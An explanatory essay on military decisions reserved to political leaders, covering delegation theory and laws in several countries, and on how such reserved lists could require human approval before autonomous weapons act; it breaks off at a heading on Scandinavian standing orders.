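# Military decisions reserved to political leaders, and how the lists could bind autonomous systems

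## What a reserved military decision is

A reserved military decision is an action that armed forces may take only if a named political or civilian office approves it, usually a head of government, a defence minister or a cabinet. These actions range from going to war to dropping a single bomb on a building. A reserved list is a written set of such decisions, which may be in one document or spread across a constitution, several statutes and secret orders. Commanders make decisions that are not on the list themselves, within the law and their orders.

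Governments have used such lists for nuclear weapons, operations on foreign territory and strikes likely to kill civilians. Now that weapons can find and attack targets without an operator, the lists could also name the actions that a machine may not carry out until a person has approved them.

### Chain of command and civilian control

Armed forces work through a chain of command, which carries orders down and requests for permission up. It commonly runs from the head of government through the defence minister and one or more senior commanders to a ship's crew or a platoon on patrol. In the United States, the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and a statute sets the next steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on command and control explains that operational orders go from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the heads of the combatant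 commands, which are joint headquarters such as US Central Command. The Army, Navy and other services organise, train and equip the forces but do not direct them in operations. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, advises the President but does not command the fighting forces.

The top two links in that chain are civilians by design. Civilian control of the military means that people who answer to voters, directly or through someone else, decide what force is for and when to use it. Officers advise them and carry out their decisions. In a 2022 open letter published by War on the Rocks, former defense secretaries and former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs called civilian control "part of the bedrock foundation of American democracy". Because no minister can approve every shot, most decisions must be delegated, and a reserved list identifies those that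 are not.

Soldiers mostly encounter these reservations in their rules of engagement, the orders that specify when, against whom and how they may use force, and who must approve it. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, describes these rules as a way of getting guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense to deployed units, which may be out of contact with higher authority when they need it. The rules can be stricter than the law of war. For example, a government that wants to avoid escalation or worries about opinion abroad can withhold a weapon that the law would allow.

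Rules of engagement also permit force without ordering it. The official US definition describes the circumstances in which forces "will" engage. Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a paper from the office that runs joint training for the US military, recommends reading "will" as "are authorized to". When the rules permit force, commanders and operators still choose whether to fire.

### Two meanings of pre-authorisation

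"Pre-authorisation" can refer to two nearly opposite arrangements. In one, a commander must get approval before acting. In the other, called predelegation, the leader has approved the action in advance, and the commander can take it without asking again if stated conditions arise. President Eisenhower's secret nuclear instructions of the late 1950s are the best-known example of predelegation. "This strike requires pre-authorisation" therefore means that the commander cannot make the decision alone, while "commanders have pre-authorisation for this strike" means that they can.

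The US standing rules of engagement, which date from 2005, apply to all American military operations abroad. They state that a unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. The commander doesn't need to ask Washington first. The rules treat this right as inherent rather than granted by superiors, but for a commander under fire the effect is the same as approval given in advance.

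Under the same rules, only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise US forces to defend foreign troops or foreign nationals. A captain whose ship is attacked can shoot back at once, but needs that authorisation to defend a foreign vessel from the same attacker. The rules also contain tables of "supplemental measures", sorted by who may approve them: the President or the Secretary, a combatant commander, or a subordinate commander. *Rules of Engagement* points out that the measures reserved to the higher offices are permissive, meaning that forces may generally not use the tactic or weapon until the office allows it. Those left to subordinate commanders are restrictive, meaning that forces may use the tactic or weapon until a commander forbids it.

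Both meanings can apply in turn within one decision. Once the proper authority declares an enemy force hostile, US units may attack its members on sight, without waiting for a hostile act. The declaration needs approval beforehand, and the attacks that follow from it are then already approved.

### The parts of a list entry

A usable entry in a reserved list has six parts. It names the action and the trigger, which is the condition that makes approval necessary. It names the approving office and states whether that office may delegate the decision to someone lower down. It also sets a time limit and a default on silence, which is what the commander or the system must do if no answer arrives in time. Here is an entry for an invented country with a tense northern border.

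| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Firing any weapon at a target across the northern border |
| Trigger | The aim point lies north of the border line on the army's current map |
| Approving office | Minister of defence |
| Delegation | To the deputy minister only, in writing, for at most 48 hours |
| Time limit | The minister has 30 minutes to answer; an approval lapses after six hours |
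| Default on silence | Do not fire; keep the target under observation and send the request again |

Suppose a drone crew sees a rocket launcher 300 metres beyond the line. A strike there needs the minister's approval, so the crew's commander requests it. The minister is on a flight and does not reply. After half an hour, the commander still may not fire without approval. The deputy can give it only if the minister signed the power over before leaving. The entry doesn't cover what the commander may do if the launcher fires on the unit, so its drafter should have added an exception for self-defence.

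The action reflects what the government cares about, here a border incident that could start a war, while the trigger is a fact that a lieutenant or software can check. "Any strike that might escalate the conflict" would describe the government's worry fairly well but would be useless as a trigger, because two officers looking at the same launcher could disagree about whether striking it might escalate the conflict.

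The entry for a reserved decision needs to state whether the power can be delegated, because not all powers can be. In the US system, combatant commanders cannot delegate their full authority to anyone, but they can delegate "operational control", the narrower power to organise forces and assign them tasks, to subordinates. Joint Staff J7 notes more generally that lower approval levels speed up decisions but carry some risk, so everyone involved needs the same understanding of who may approve what.

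The last row of the table does the most to determine which kind of pre-authorisation the country has. If the entry is "do not fire", the minister's approval is a condition of acting. If it is "if the minister is out of reach and rockets have landed on our side, fire", the entry is a predelegation. A third option is to escalate the request when no answer comes. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a US memorandum of September 2026 on approvals for counter-drone equipment gives every approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and an escalation route. A requester who has heard nothing after 30 days must notify the Secretary's front office. The memorandum covers getting equipment to the troops, not the rules for using it, but it addresses the same problem of an approver who does not answer.

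### What exactly a person approves

An approval can cover a type of weapon, its deployment, a mission or a single strike. A loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target, can go through all four kinds of approval.

To approve a type of weapon, officials judge the design, the tests and the legal review and decide whether the armed forces may have such a weapon at all. The US senior review works at this level. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and three again before fielding. Deployment is the choice of whether to send the munitions and their crews to a particular theatre. Joint Staff J7 gives an example of a refusal, the President's decision in March 2011 not to put ground troops into Libya, which bound all later military planning. A commander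 then approves a mission, such as sending a dozen munitions over one valley between two and four in the morning to attack artillery. Finally, someone may approve a single strike on a particular gun at a particular moment. At this level, a casualty threshold sends a strike to a higher office when planners expect more than a set number of civilian deaths.

Much of the confusion about "human approval" of autonomous weapons comes from mixing up these four. A ministry that only reviewed its weapons' designs five years ago can truthfully announce that people approve every autonomous weapon it uses, and a listener may think this means that someone looks at each target. An approved type of weapon can carry out thousands of engagements that its reviewers never see.

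The US position in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons deliberately spreads human involvement over several of these levels. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes lawyers reviewing the weapon before it reaches the field, commanders setting the limits of the mission, and operators monitoring and stepping in when required. Partly for this reason, the American delegates prefer "human judgment" to "human control". States disagree about whether this division of responsibility is enough, but they can't debate it usefully without saying which approval they mean.

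### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

US policy classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how advanced the machine is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let an operator intervene and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The operator has to make only that selection, and the weapon may do the rest by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in.

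A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. This distinction is less clear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose.

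People outside the Pentagon more often describe human control in terms of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches the Pentagon's terms to this vocabulary: a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", a supervised one has a human "on the loop", and a fully autonomous one has the human "out of the loop". A semi-autonomous weapon does not attack a target until a person selects it, while a supervised one attacks unless a person stops it. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, the semi-autonomous weapon therefore does not attack, but the supervised one does.

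Phrases like "human in the loop" are unclear about which of the four approvals they refer to. CSIS, a Washington think tank, observed in 2022 in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop" never appeared in Defense Department policy. The phrase has since appeared in revised US targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reporters read in 2026 and described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems with future ones in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements need not conflict, because the doctrine's prediction is about future systems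 and the official was describing current ones. But a critical operational decision could concern a campaign, a mission or one target, and the amount of human control the official promised depends on which is meant.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous also depends on the rules for its use, not just its hardware. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must decide whether it attacks, which puts the person in the loop. The official definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system *can* do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous one depends on what its users *intend*, so a drone like the Altius arguably fits both. A government can therefore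 make a capable weapon less autonomous by writing a rule, without changing the machine, and can reverse the rule just as easily.

All of these definitions come from the directive's January 2023 text, which the president, in a June 2026 memorandum, told the Pentagon to update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new text should also cover the software that picks targets and assigns drones to them, because the choice of what to strike is moving from the munition to that software. A reserved-list entry that binds only the drone will not cover targets selected on a server before takeoff.

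### Why the lists need piecing together

Few governments publish a single list of the military decisions they reserve. According to Joint Staff J7, the authority to act in the United States comes from the Constitution, statutes, court decisions, regulations and policy, and these sources keep growing in number and complexity. Like outside researchers, military staffs can find no existing document that shows who may approve what, so some draw up their own table, called an "authorities matrix".

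Much of the material is also secret. The self-defence section of the US standing rules of engagement is public and mentions tables of measures reserved to the President and the Secretary of Defense, but the complete rules are classified. A country's list therefore has to be pieced together from texts that differ in date and legal force. Later orders may have changed some of these texts without notice, and a decision may be reserved even if no public text mentions it.

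## The theory of what to reserve and what to delegate

Most of the theory of reserved decisions comes from the study of nuclear weapons, where delegating too much or too little does the most harm. Its main ideas also apply to decisions with lower stakes, although the time available differs.

### The always/never dilemma

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named the central problem the "always/never dilemma". Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to go off otherwise, but measures that serve one aim usually harm the other. Arceneaux (2023) gives an example from each side in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*. Predelegating use to field commanders speeds the response to an attack, but fewer people then have to agree before someone fires. Adding layers of oversight makes unwanted use less likely, but gives an enemy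 more time to destroy the weapons or kill the leadership.

The "never" side covers accidental and unauthorised use. Accidents come from mishandling or faulty design. Unauthorised use happens when the people holding the weapons fire them without political approval. They may be pursuing their own aims. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) notes that a field commander in a crisis may also see no other way to avoid defeat. A reserved list mainly addresses unauthorised use.

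In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers describe a "trilemma", because American leaders also wanted much tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. Some measures that ensured this control made the other two aims harder to reconcile. Feaver and Geers doubt that the dilemma applies to cyber weapons in the same way, since a cyber attack is unlikely to threaten the country's existence. Most conventional strikes are also unlikely to threaten it, so a government can accept more error in both directions with those strikes.

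### Assertive and delegative control

Under assertive control, political leaders keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, and often physical control of the weapons, to themselves. Under delegative control, commanders hold usable weapons and have more freedom to decide. According to Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, when orders from the centre stop, an assertive system "fails safe", meaning that the weapons stay unused, while a delegative one "fails deadly", meaning that the people holding them can still fire.

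Narang also criticises the two-way division. Every nuclear state must at some point give weapon operators the ability to fire, so the useful question is when. Arceneaux's 2023 paper sorts states by that timing. Delegative states do this in peacetime, "conditional" states early in a crisis, and assertive states late in one. Arceneaux puts Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China in the assertive one.

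Both authors write about the ability to use a weapon, which can differ from the authority to use it. A submarine crew, for example, may be able to launch a missile without having the authority to do so. A reserved list determines only who has the authority, and it limits ability only if a physical device, such as a permissive action link, enforces it.

Feaver's theory has not predicted states' choices well. It implied that states with firm civilian control of the military would delegate more. Arceneaux found the opposite in India and Pakistan, where greater military involvement in politics went with procedures that favour quick use. Threats and vulnerability explained the difference only weakly. This evidence comes from two countries, but it suggests that a state's list can reflect who holds power at home as much as any weighing of risks.

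### Prior approval or later punishment

Leaders cannot watch everything their forces do. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. Feaver applied the idea to civilian control in the 2003 book *Armed Servants*, arguing that military obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether Feaver's account fits African states, explains that officers are "working" when they do what the civilians want and "shirking" when they don't, so a general who fights hard for an objective that the cabinet rejected is shirking.

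Before the military acts, civilians can narrow what they delegate, for instance through rules of engagement or a reserved list. Afterwards, they can investigate, cut budgets, force officers to retire or put them on trial. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises one of Feaver's predictions: the more monitoring costs, the less intrusive it will be. Better communications have lowered that cost. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect commanders who see their autonomy disappearing to bargain more with the president over how much to commit to a crisis.

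Punishment is also uncertain. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two generals they consider clearly insubordinate. Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, while Colin Powell, who resisted President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, finished his normal term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

The economics of accidents helps with the choice between control before an act and sanctions after it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In military terms, commanders' better knowledge of the battlefield and the burden of constant requests for approval favour delegation with later punishment. The case for prior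 approval is stronger when nobody could make good the damage, as when a captain starts a war that no court martial can undo. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* finds that using both methods together is generally better than using either alone.

Punishment works even less well for a machine, which has no career or liberty to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that the usual tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement were developed around human agents. A government can still punish the people who built or deployed an autonomous weapon, but the threat of a trial will not deter the weapon itself, so the government has to rely more on limits set in advance.

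### A rule for one decision

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Reserve a decision when

(p_s − p_a)·L > d·M + c

The left side is the expected harm that approval prevents, and the right side is the expected harm from missed actions plus the burden of seeking approval. The rule comes from comparing the totals for delegating and reserving a decision. Delegating it causes an average harm of p_s·L, all from wrong actions. Reserving it causes p_a·L from the wrong actions that still happen, plus d·M from actions that come too late, plus c for the burden of asking. The table defines each symbol and works through two cases with invented numbers in arbitrary units of harm: a strike on a rocket launcher across a tense border, and a warship's decision to shoot at an object closing on it fast.

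| Symbol | Meaning | Launcher across the border | Object closing on a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_s | Chance of a wrong action without approval | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| p_a | Chance of a wrong action when approval is required | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| L | Cost of a wrong action | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| d | Chance that approval comes too late | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| M | Cost of the missed action | 50 | 500 |
| c | Cost of asking | 1 | 1 |
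| (p_s − p_a)·L | Harm prevented by approval | 15 | 15 |
| d·M + c | Cost of approval | 6 | 451 |
| Result | | Reserve | Delegate |

The border decision stays reserved until the chance of a late answer passes 0.28. The ship's decision should clearly be delegated, because even an approver who never made a mistake would raise the left side only to 20, while the right side is 451. To reserve it at that level of delay, the government would have to rate the harm of a wrong shot above about 30,000, thirty times the figure in the table. Reserving a decision despite long delays therefore makes sense only when a mistake would be catastrophic, as it would be with most uses of nuclear weapons.

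Researchers who study when AI agents should ask for help have derived similar rules. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent asks a person whenever its confidence falls below one minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error. With the table's values of 1 and 1,000, the threshold is 99.9 percent, so an agent that is 98 percent sure should ask. This version assumes that the person's answer is right and arrives in time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for the reliability of the senior decision-maker. Its condition for the last step of a task is the inequality above with d set to zero, so the military version mainly adds delay.

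The rule compares full delegation with a reservation under which silence means no. Predelegation is a third choice, in which the commander asks and then acts if no answer comes by the deadline. After the deadline, the expected loss is p_s·L from acting, which is 20 in both cases, and M from holding back. On the table's numbers, the commander at the border should therefore ask the minister but fire if the minister does not answer. A government that wants silence to mean "do not fire" there must set the loss from a wrong strike above 2,500.

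### The case for a short list

Feaver and Geers note that a cyber attack has often done its damage before even the local commander has gathered the evidence, so some automated response is inevitable. Speed is a good reason to delegate defensive actions, but it applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. Feaver and Geers also point out that hackers' preparations move at human speed, through many steps that defenders can spot, and that an aggressive counterattack itself takes planning, which leaves time to request permission. They reach a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. The case for predelegating air-defence warheads was stronger than for offensive ones, because the chance to use them would pass quickly (a high d in the rule) and they would explode mainly in American and Canadian airspace (a lower L).

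Communications can also fail completely, and an enemy may attack them to make that happen. Handing the decision to the next surviving official is a poor remedy, since an attack could kill several successors at once and few of them would know the war plans. Feaver and Geers think predelegation works better, because it lets commanders act when the president can't be reached, while the decision legally remains the president's. So the decision can stay on the list, with a stated exception. But a commander who must be able to act alone needs everything required to give a valid order, and could use it to make an unauthorised order look genuine.

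People close to the fighting often know more about it than their superiors, which is a reason to delegate even when communications work. In 2014 David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, urged leaders to give engagement authority to the people closest to the problem. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) extends this idea to uncrewed systems with the example of a driverless vehicle that evacuates casualties, where the commander sets the intent and the vehicle handles the local execution. But a commander does not learn about a negotiation in the capital or an ally's fears by being close to a target. In June 1958, while discussing advance permission to fire nuclear air-defence weapons, President Eisenhower recalled Clausewitz's view that war is a political act and said that civil authorities would therefore seek control. Local knowledge is a much stronger reason to delegate when the doubt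 is about what the target is than when it is about what the strike would set off.

### The case for a long list

The fear of escalation supports reserving more decisions. Arceneaux argues that handing over nuclear weapons early in a crisis, when misperception is most likely, can look like preparation for an attack and loosens political oversight just as leaders may want to calm things down. Assertive control is the safest arrangement in a crisis, but it leaves the state's forces more exposed to a first strike. The argument supports reserving only acts that could widen a war, so a longer list that covers routine strikes needs some other reason.

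Legitimacy could be a reason to reserve a decision for a minister even when an officer would choose better. In Feaver's phrase, "civilians have the right to be wrong", because voters can remove them but cannot remove a general. However, Feaver also thinks civilians should control which decisions are left to the military, so a minister who delegates strikes knowingly and in writing has exercised that control. Feaver wants civilian decisions to be substantive and not merely nominal, which means that a minister who approves forty requests a day without reading them has lost control.

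Supporters of a long list also want someone to answer for each act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian defence policy, which requires an identifiable accountable officer for every function that uses AI and does not allow accountability to pass to a technology. The paper's proposed legal design keeps that officer on record throughout without sending them every action, and each delegation down the chain carries narrower authority than the one above it. Good records can therefore provide much of the accountability that supporters want from a long list, if someone is willing to act on them.

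The entries on a list also compete for a minister's limited attention, so drafters who consider each one separately can miss the harm of a long list. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that depend on limited human attention and incur a penalty for each period they wait. Each new entry on a minister's list can likewise delay the answers to all the others and raise their d. If the minister starts approving by reflex, p_a rises as well. Drafters should therefore reserve the decisions with the largest gap between the two sides of the inequality and leave out those that barely satisfy it.

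### Cases that nobody foresaw

Any list of reserved decisions will miss something. Feaver and Geers make this point about predelegation, which requires leaders to decide in advance for situations they can "only dimly" imagine. Narrow instructions may not fit the event, and loose ones give the commander more latitude than anyone wants with nuclear weapons.

The usual way to handle cases that a list doesn't clearly cover is a residual clause, which sends them to a higher office. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version that software developers already use, in which the system first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. Applying that rule to human commanders would reverse the normal presumption that they may decide whatever the list doesn't reserve, and it would flood headquarters with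 requests. A clause for officers should therefore cover only cases that are both new and serious. An autonomous weapon can work under the stricter software rule because it starts with no general authority.

The harder problem is getting a machine to detect that a case is new. Suppose a drone that looks for rocket launchers classifies a crane folded on the back of a truck as a launcher with 99 percent confidence. A person might notice something odd, but the software would treat the truck as an ordinary target and not escalate the decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers partial protection with a rule that requires approval if confidence is low *or* the action is on a list of irreversible ones. Firing at the truck is irreversible, so it would need approval even at 99 percent confidence. The residual clause can therefore supplement the named entries but not replace them.

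A military clause also needs its own default for when no one answers. The common law of agency has a narrow exception for emergencies. *Governing AI Agents* notes that an agent who can't reach the principal may appoint a subagent when the principal's interests require action. The military clause could likewise allow a short list of protective acts, such as shooting down an incoming missile or withdrawing, and forbid everything else until someone answers.

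### What the rule leaves out

The value of p_a depends partly on the approver's own mistakes. If the minister is no better than the commander at telling right strikes from wrong ones, the left side is zero and approval only adds delay. That could easily happen when both rely on the same information. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that an AI agent that chooses what to look up also shapes the information the commander reasons with. An approver who sees only the agent's summary may repeat its error. The difference p_s − p_a therefore has to be measured in experiments, not assumed from the approver's rank.

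The rule also treats each decision separately, while a fault in shared software can affect every drone that runs it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which errors spread through actions that nobody has reviewed. In that model, people should check roughly a fifth of actions even when the expected harm of one unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it. If errors did not spread, the best policy would be to check none. Applying the rule to one strike at a time will therefore tend to favor too much delegation to autonomous systems.

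Publishing part of the list can deter other states from attacking, but publishing too much detail shows an enemy which offices to cut off. Because L and M are political judgements, two governments can apply the rule correctly to the same strike and disagree.

The rule's most serious omission is deliberate misuse by the leader, because it assumes that the approving office wants to avoid wrong actions. A president who wants an unlawful strike will approve it, and a reserved list then concentrates power in the person misusing it. *Mightier Than the Sword* notes that the American founders worried mainly about civilians who commanded the military, having seen what rulers like George III could do. Requiring the consent of a second office, such as a legislature, reduces that danger but makes a late answer more likely.

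## Constitutions, statutes and court rulings that name who decides

Most public laws reserve the gravest military decisions for elected leaders, but they differ on what happens when those leaders cannot answer in time. Germany's constitutional court does not allow a single minister to decide for the cabinet, however urgent the case. Japan and Australia let ministers approve an action before the need arises. Denmark and Norway order forces under attack to fight without first asking for permission.

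### Starting a war and sending troops abroad

Israel has no single written constitution, but its Basic Laws serve many of the same functions. Under section 40 of the Basic Law on the government, only the cabinet may start a war, though it may delegate the decision to a committee of ministers. In April 2018 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, let the prime minister and the defence minister decide together in extreme circumstances, but it removed that power less than three months later. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the smaller security cabinet made the decision to go to war under section 40.

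The reservation also covers a significant military action that is almost certain to lead to war, but it exempts actions needed to defend the state and public security. Whether a raid needs a cabinet vote therefore depends on a forecast of whether it will start a war, and the people who want to carry out the raid may well be the ones making that forecast.

Under Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send armed forces on operations abroad. Its request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag may accept or reject the request but not amend it. A request for a small deployment is approved automatically unless a parliamentary group or five percent of the members ask for a full debate within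 seven days.

When danger allows no delay, the German government may send troops before asking the Bundestag for approval, but it must bring them home if the Bundestag refuses. The same exception covers rescues that a public debate would endanger. In 2015 the constitutional court ruled on a 2011 evacuation flight from Libya. It held that the government must inform the Bundestag about such an operation but does not need a vote if the operation is already over.

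Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, normally requires the Bundestag to declare a "state of defence" with the consent of the upper house. If an armed attack begins and the federal authorities cannot act at once, Article 115a treats the declaration as made when the attack started.

### The rulings on hijacked aircraft

German law is stricter about using the armed forces at home. In January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed and surrendered. The incident, coming after the attacks of 11 September 2001, led to the Aviation Security Act of 2005.

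The act required fighter pilots first to observe the aircraft, warn it and try to redirect it. If that failed, they could force it off course, make it land, threaten force or fire warning shots. They could shoot it down only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member deputising for the minister, could give that order. This was an unusually complete entry for a reserved list because it specified an action, a checkable set of steps, a named office and a single permitted deputy.

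The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck the shoot-down power out entirely. Its best-known reason is that a state which kills innocent passengers and crew to save others treats them as objects, violating the Basic Law's guarantee that human dignity is inviolable. The court rejected the argument that the passengers would die anyway, holding that a life has the same protection however little of it remains. It also called the idea that, by boarding, travellers consent to being shot down "an entirely preposterous fiction".

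The judges also doubted that the minister could know enough. An airline pilots' association had told them that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft and that the hijackers' aims would often remain guesswork until the end. The cabin crews' union added that the situation on board could change within seconds, while messages passed unreliably from cabin to cockpit to ground. In terms of the earlier inequality, these doubts suggest that requiring the minister's approval would do little to reduce the chance of a wrong action. But the ruling on dignity does not depend on that chance. Even a perfectly informed minister could not lawfully give the order, however many lives on the ground it might save, and moving the decision to a higher office would not make it lawful.

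The dignity objection does not apply to an aircraft with only attackers on board or to one with nobody on board. The court still struck down the whole provision because it found that the federal parliament had no power to enact it. One reason was that, in its view, Article 35 of the Basic Law allows the armed forces to help in disasters but not to use military weapons. The court's two senates, ruling together in the *Plenarentscheidung* (2012), partly abandoned that view and accepted that the forces could use military means at home in exceptional cases.

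The other reason survived. When a disaster threatens more than one of Germany's federal states, Article 35 gives the decision to deploy troops to the federal government, meaning the chancellor and all the ministers acting together as a cabinet. The 2005 act let the defence minister decide, in consultation with the interior minister, when the cabinet could not meet in time. In *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), the Federal Constitutional Court declared that power void too, because the cabinet must decide "as a collegial body, even in the event of an emergency".

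In its 2006 judgment, the court had already observed that there would generally be too little time for a cabinet decision. It treated this as a reason the statute failed rather than a reason to relax the constitution. Requiring the whole cabinet to decide also protects the Länder, whose police powers the federal forces would be taking over. A deployment across several Länder is therefore reserved to the cabinet, even though its decision will very probably come too late, and the default without a decision is to do nothing.

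Under the 2013 order, pilots may check, divert or warn an aircraft as technical help to air traffic control, without any decision to deploy the armed forces. Oddly, once it is clear that the aircraft is a weapon, that basis no longer applies, and the pilots lose some of their authority until the responsible office makes a deployment decision.

### Germany's 2026 law on drones

The German government could return to the subject with drones because they carry no passengers. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), a government bill to amend the Aviation Security Act, responded to a rise in reported drone flights over power plants and similar sites. The Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026) records that members passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026. Deutschlandfunk's *Bundeswehr bekommt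 mehr Rechte zur Abwehr von Drohnen* (2026), a public radio report, says the police could already ask the armed forces for help, but the new law explicitly allows soldiers to shoot drones down.

For an emergency within one Land, the old text gave the decision to the Federal *Minister* of Defence, in consultation with the interior minister. The new text gives it to the Federal *Ministry* of Defence, at the request of the Land, and the interior ministry only has to be told. According to the federal government, the change is meant to speed up decisions by allowing delegation inside the ministry. The bill's explanatory memorandum gives the head of the air force as an example of someone who could receive powers over individual measures. A small change in wording can therefore turn a decision reserved to one person into one reserved to an institution.

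Soldiers may now use weapons or other means, such as jammers, to prevent a "particularly grave accident". According to the memorandum, they may do so only if the circumstances indicate that the drone will attack people or critical infrastructure and force is the only way to stop it. The new paragraph itself does not include these conditions, so software built from the statute's wording alone would miss them, although the law's general requirement of proportionality still applies.

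The office that decides also depends on facts a radar operator may not have. The Bundestag's research service notes that the armed forces may already use force against any drone over their own sites. The German government treats a military drone that a foreign state sends into the country as a matter of national defence, which has a separate legal basis. The ministry decides how to respond to an attack on a stadium in one Land, but the cabinet still decides when a disaster threatens several Länder. The memorandum lists near-simultaneous drone attacks in many places among the cases for the new powers, yet these attacks are the most likely to cross Land borders and so need cabinet approval, which is the slowest.

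The law has not ended the dispute over drone defence. After a failed drone attack at Leipzig airport, Volmer (2026), in *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?*, reported a debate over whether the military should take charge of it. One expert thought the police would be unable to cope by the time they faced drones guided through fibre-optic cable, if not sooner. By September, the federal government was discussing further powers with the Länder, according to *Beratungen über Regeln für private Drohnenabwehr* (2026).

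### Approval before the event in Japan and Australia

A ballistic missile may reach Japan within minutes of launch. Article 82-3 of the Self-Defense Forces Act provides two ways to authorise its destruction. Under the first, if the defence minister sees a risk that a missile will come towards Japan, the minister obtains the prime minister's approval and orders units to destroy any missile that does. Once the risk has passed, the minister must cancel the order, again with the prime minister's approval.

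The second route is for a sudden change that leaves no time to get that approval. The minister draws up emergency procedures, the prime minister approves them, and the minister then gives the units an advance order that applies for a fixed period. The defence minister used this route in March 2009, before a North Korean rocket launch. If the forces act under either route, the prime minister must promptly report the result to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

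Both routes delegate the decision to fire in advance. The order is given before the missile arrives, and the crew at the launcher decides whether a particular object meets its terms. On the first route the prime minister approves an order in response to a recognised threat, and on the second a set of procedures for a threat that may never appear. Japanese politicians keep control of the conditions and the dates, which is probably as much as they can keep when the flight time is so short.

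Australia uses a similar method for violence inside the country. Part IIIAAA of the Defence Act 1903 allows the governor-general, who represents the monarch and acts on ministers' advice, to call out the armed forces when three "authorising Ministers" are satisfied that the conditions hold. These ministers are the prime minister, the attorney-general and the defence minister. An ordinary call-out order lasts at most 20 days.

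A contingent order applies only if the circumstances it specifies arise. Ministers can use one when they foresee a threat, for instance during a summit, and expect there would be too little time to make an ordinary order. Parliament first created contingent orders for threats from the air and in 2018 extended them to threats on land and at sea. If a sudden emergency arises and no contingent order covers it, the prime minister alone can make an expedited order, which lapses after five days.

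Calling out the forces doesn't by itself settle whether they may destroy an aircraft, because other provisions in the same part of the act regulate that and other uses of force. So an Australian contingent order is closer to approving a deployment in advance than to approving a shot, whereas the Japanese order also covers firing the interceptor.

### Standing orders in Scandinavia

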